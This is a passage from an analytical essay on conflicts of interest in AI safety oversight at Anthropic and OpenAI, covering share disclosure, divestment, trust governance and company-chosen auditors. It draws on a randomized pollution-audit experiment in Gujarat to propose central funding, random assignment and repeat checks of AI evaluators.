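Experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If Drake Thomas is right that bias at Anthropic would not feel like deception to the people who have it, readers of the company's research will rarely get such a clear signal.

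A second opinion helps only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed conflicted advice properly only if it was clearly biased, it arrived together with unbiased advice, and they knew which was which. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report met some of these conditions. Readers could find out what interests each side had, but the review came out in November, and Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" was not clearly biased. Publishing the company's report and the outside review on the same day would be an easy way to fix the timing.

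The better argument for disclosure may be that it changes the behavior of the people who have to disclose. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on health and safety warnings, where any benefits came more often from companies changing their practices than from readers acting on the information. An evaluator who had to state above her findings that she holds $10 million in Anthropic shares might well sell some of them.

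### Selling the shares

Divestment, or selling the stake, removes a financial interest that disclosure leaves in place. An evaluator who has sold her shares loses nothing when the price falls. But if she still works for the company, she keeps her salary and unvested equity, so selling is only a partial remedy unless the company also pays her in cash from then on. Under Anthropic's selling rules, even someone willing to sell would have to wait until about spring 2027.

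Leaving the company can remove the financial conflict more fully. Mills reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day, and giving up his unvested shares probably helped people believe him. But he also gave up his access to the models, which is a serious drawback for a researcher who wants to test them.

The case of Collin Burns shows a problem that selling shares can't solve. In spring 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests the newest models for the government. Under federal conflict-of-interest law he would have had to give up any Anthropic shares or get a waiver like the ones David Sacks received.

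Burns lost the job almost as soon as he got it. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The department's explanation to Mitchell (2026), reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, was milder. It said it had decided to go in a different direction. While Burns was still completing his paperwork, the department picked Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from President Trump's first term. Neither account mentions shares.

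Anthropic was then fighting the administration over military use of its models, so politics probably explains the decision better than any worry that Burns would favor his old employer. Still, anyone with that worry could fairly point out that selling a stake does not end friendships or change beliefs. Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic, but there are so few frontier AI firms that this would have kept the center's director out of much of its work.

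Fall resigned within about three months, and the head of the center's parent agency took over temporarily. Government testers can work without an AI company's money, but they still depend on the government's continued support.

### Trustees who own nothing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives people who own no shares in the company power over its board, while staff keep their shares. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic describes its five trustees as financially disinterested. The board chose the first trustees after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms. They vote through a special share, called Class T, that carries no right to the company's profits.

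The trustees therefore have no financial reason to want a release, but they can't stop one directly. They can't dismiss Amodei either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* They would have to replace directors, who could then act. That may work for a long dispute over the company's direction, but it seems slow for a decision about a model due out next week. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions.

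The requirement to be disinterested also applies only to the trustees. The directors they elect can own shares, and directors were among the insiders allowed to sell on the first day of trading. The trustees may also know too little about AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a non-profit for alignment research, but the others came mainly from global health, charity and policy research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

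Anthropic's seven founders jointly direct a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express, so four of them can decide. Together they own only about 13% of the company's shares. Amodei's stake is about 2%, which is unusually small for a founder who runs a company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains that the extra votes let the founders keep control despite their small stakes.

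The arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster releases. It also leaves seven people who each hold about $30 billion in Anthropic shares as the main counterweight to five who hold none. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the prospectus warned investors that the setup could lead to decisions against their financial interests. An outsider worried about safety would want such decisions to be possible.

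The trust's weak point is that shareholders can abolish it. In the original design, a large enough supermajority could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the required supermajority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes.

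By the time of the IPO, according to NPR, overruling the trust required the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. The first condition protects the trust because any one founder can refuse. If the founders are united, they would still need employees' votes. Employees have a separate class of shares, Class E, which votes only on special matters, and Mowshowitz says the votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. He concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

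That gives the most influence to the staff who have pledged the most, who may be among the most public-spirited people in the company. But with Anthropic's match, a large pledge also increases the amount of money that depends on the share price. The people who can remove the disinterested trustees therefore have the largest financial stakes, whether for themselves or for causes they care about.

The trust may gain influence as founders leave and their special share expires. But because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on its nominating committee.

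When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general insisted on safety conditions. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can order the company to halt a release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over the release of an individual model. On safety questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

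But the foundation has a financial interest in the company. After the reorganization it owned about 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth around $130 billion, and its charitable plans depend on that money. If halting a release lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.3 billion, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing from a similar fall in Anthropic's value. The foundation's board also had nearly the same members as the company's, although Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's. Kolter's committee could stop a model quickly, whereas Anthropic's trustees would need much longer, though they have less reason to hesitate.

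### Auditors whom the company hires

Outside review adds a check that doesn't depend on who sits on the board. Anthropic's safety policy goes further than most, since it excludes any reviewer with a financial interest in the company and requires the trust's approval, but the company still chooses the reviewer.

The same arrangement is about to become more common. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set.

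The choice of auditor could soon matter much more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, on the law the company would like. Under that law, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, using an independent evaluator's assessment as support. A company would choose its evaluator with great care if the evaluator's report could take a product off the market.

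### What happened in Gujarat

The best evidence on what changes when companies stop choosing their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year.

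The audit system already had reasonable rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and auditors known for leniency got more work. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

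The economists took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and placed about half, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later.
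- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but when engineers measured the same chimneys, 59% of the readings were over the limit. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit, which made plants look compliant without seeming implausibly clean.

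| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The plants then cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had good reason to, since the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial and could now trust the auditors' reports.

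Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the new system didn't just attract more honest firms. This suggests that good character alone is not enough to protect safety research at AI companies. The comparison is limited, though, because an auditor who never visits a chimney is committing fraud, and nobody has shown anything like that among AI evaluators.

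The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor. If plants chose their own auditors, a lenient auditor would still win the next contract even if repeat checks showed that her reports were inaccurate.

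Competition between auditors made things worse in Gujarat because the clients wanted leniency. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a coin-jar experiment by Deck and Tracy, found that competition for clients may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary, but the clients in that experiment wanted accurate values. If AI companies hire the auditors and the public relies on the reports, competition will probably work more as it did in Gujarat.

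### Could AI evaluation copy it?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, but some parts of the system would still be easy to copy. The simplest is a central pool of money to pay evaluators. If each of the six companies in the White House agreement contributed $50 million a year, Anthropic's share would equal about six hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Evaluators would no longer need fees from the companies they judge or grants from donors who hold Anthropic shares.

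Random assignment would also remove an evaluator's incentive to soften a report to keep her access to a company, since a draw would decide where she went next. But Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to draw from, while so far only METR has employee-level access at Anthropic. Evaluators also become more useful as they learn how a company works, and frequent draws would waste some of that knowledge. Companies will object to showing their trade secrets to a stranger they didn't choose, with some justification, since a leak could help rivals build dangerous models faster.

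Repeat checks suit some tests better than others. If the company kept the same version of a model available, a second team could easily rerun a test of how often its safeguards fail, and check that the first team hadn't left out awkward results. But nobody can later measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so evaluators couldn't be paid according to how accurately they judged it. The companies also set many of the limits themselves. Anthropic replaced one of its main research thresholds with what seems a much higher one, whereas Gujarat's factories couldn't raise the legal limit for smoke when they were about to exceed it.

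The harder problem is having the authority to impose such a safeguard. 3ie, the non-profit that funded the evaluation, credits the study's influence on policy to a court that had ordered the audits, a regulator that took part from the start, and wide agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system had failed. The state adopted random assignment in 2015, using software to make the draw so that neither officials nor auditors could influence it.

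American AI companies are under no such court order, and the federal testing center lost its director twice in a few months. A smaller trial could work without a court order or steady leadership at the center. The six companies could keep choosing their own auditors, while the testing center picked a second team at random, paid from the pool, to repeat a fifth of the checks. If the two teams' results rarely differed, that would be some reason to trust auditors the companies choose. The companies would have to agree to admit the second team and publish the comparison, and their commitments so far require neither.
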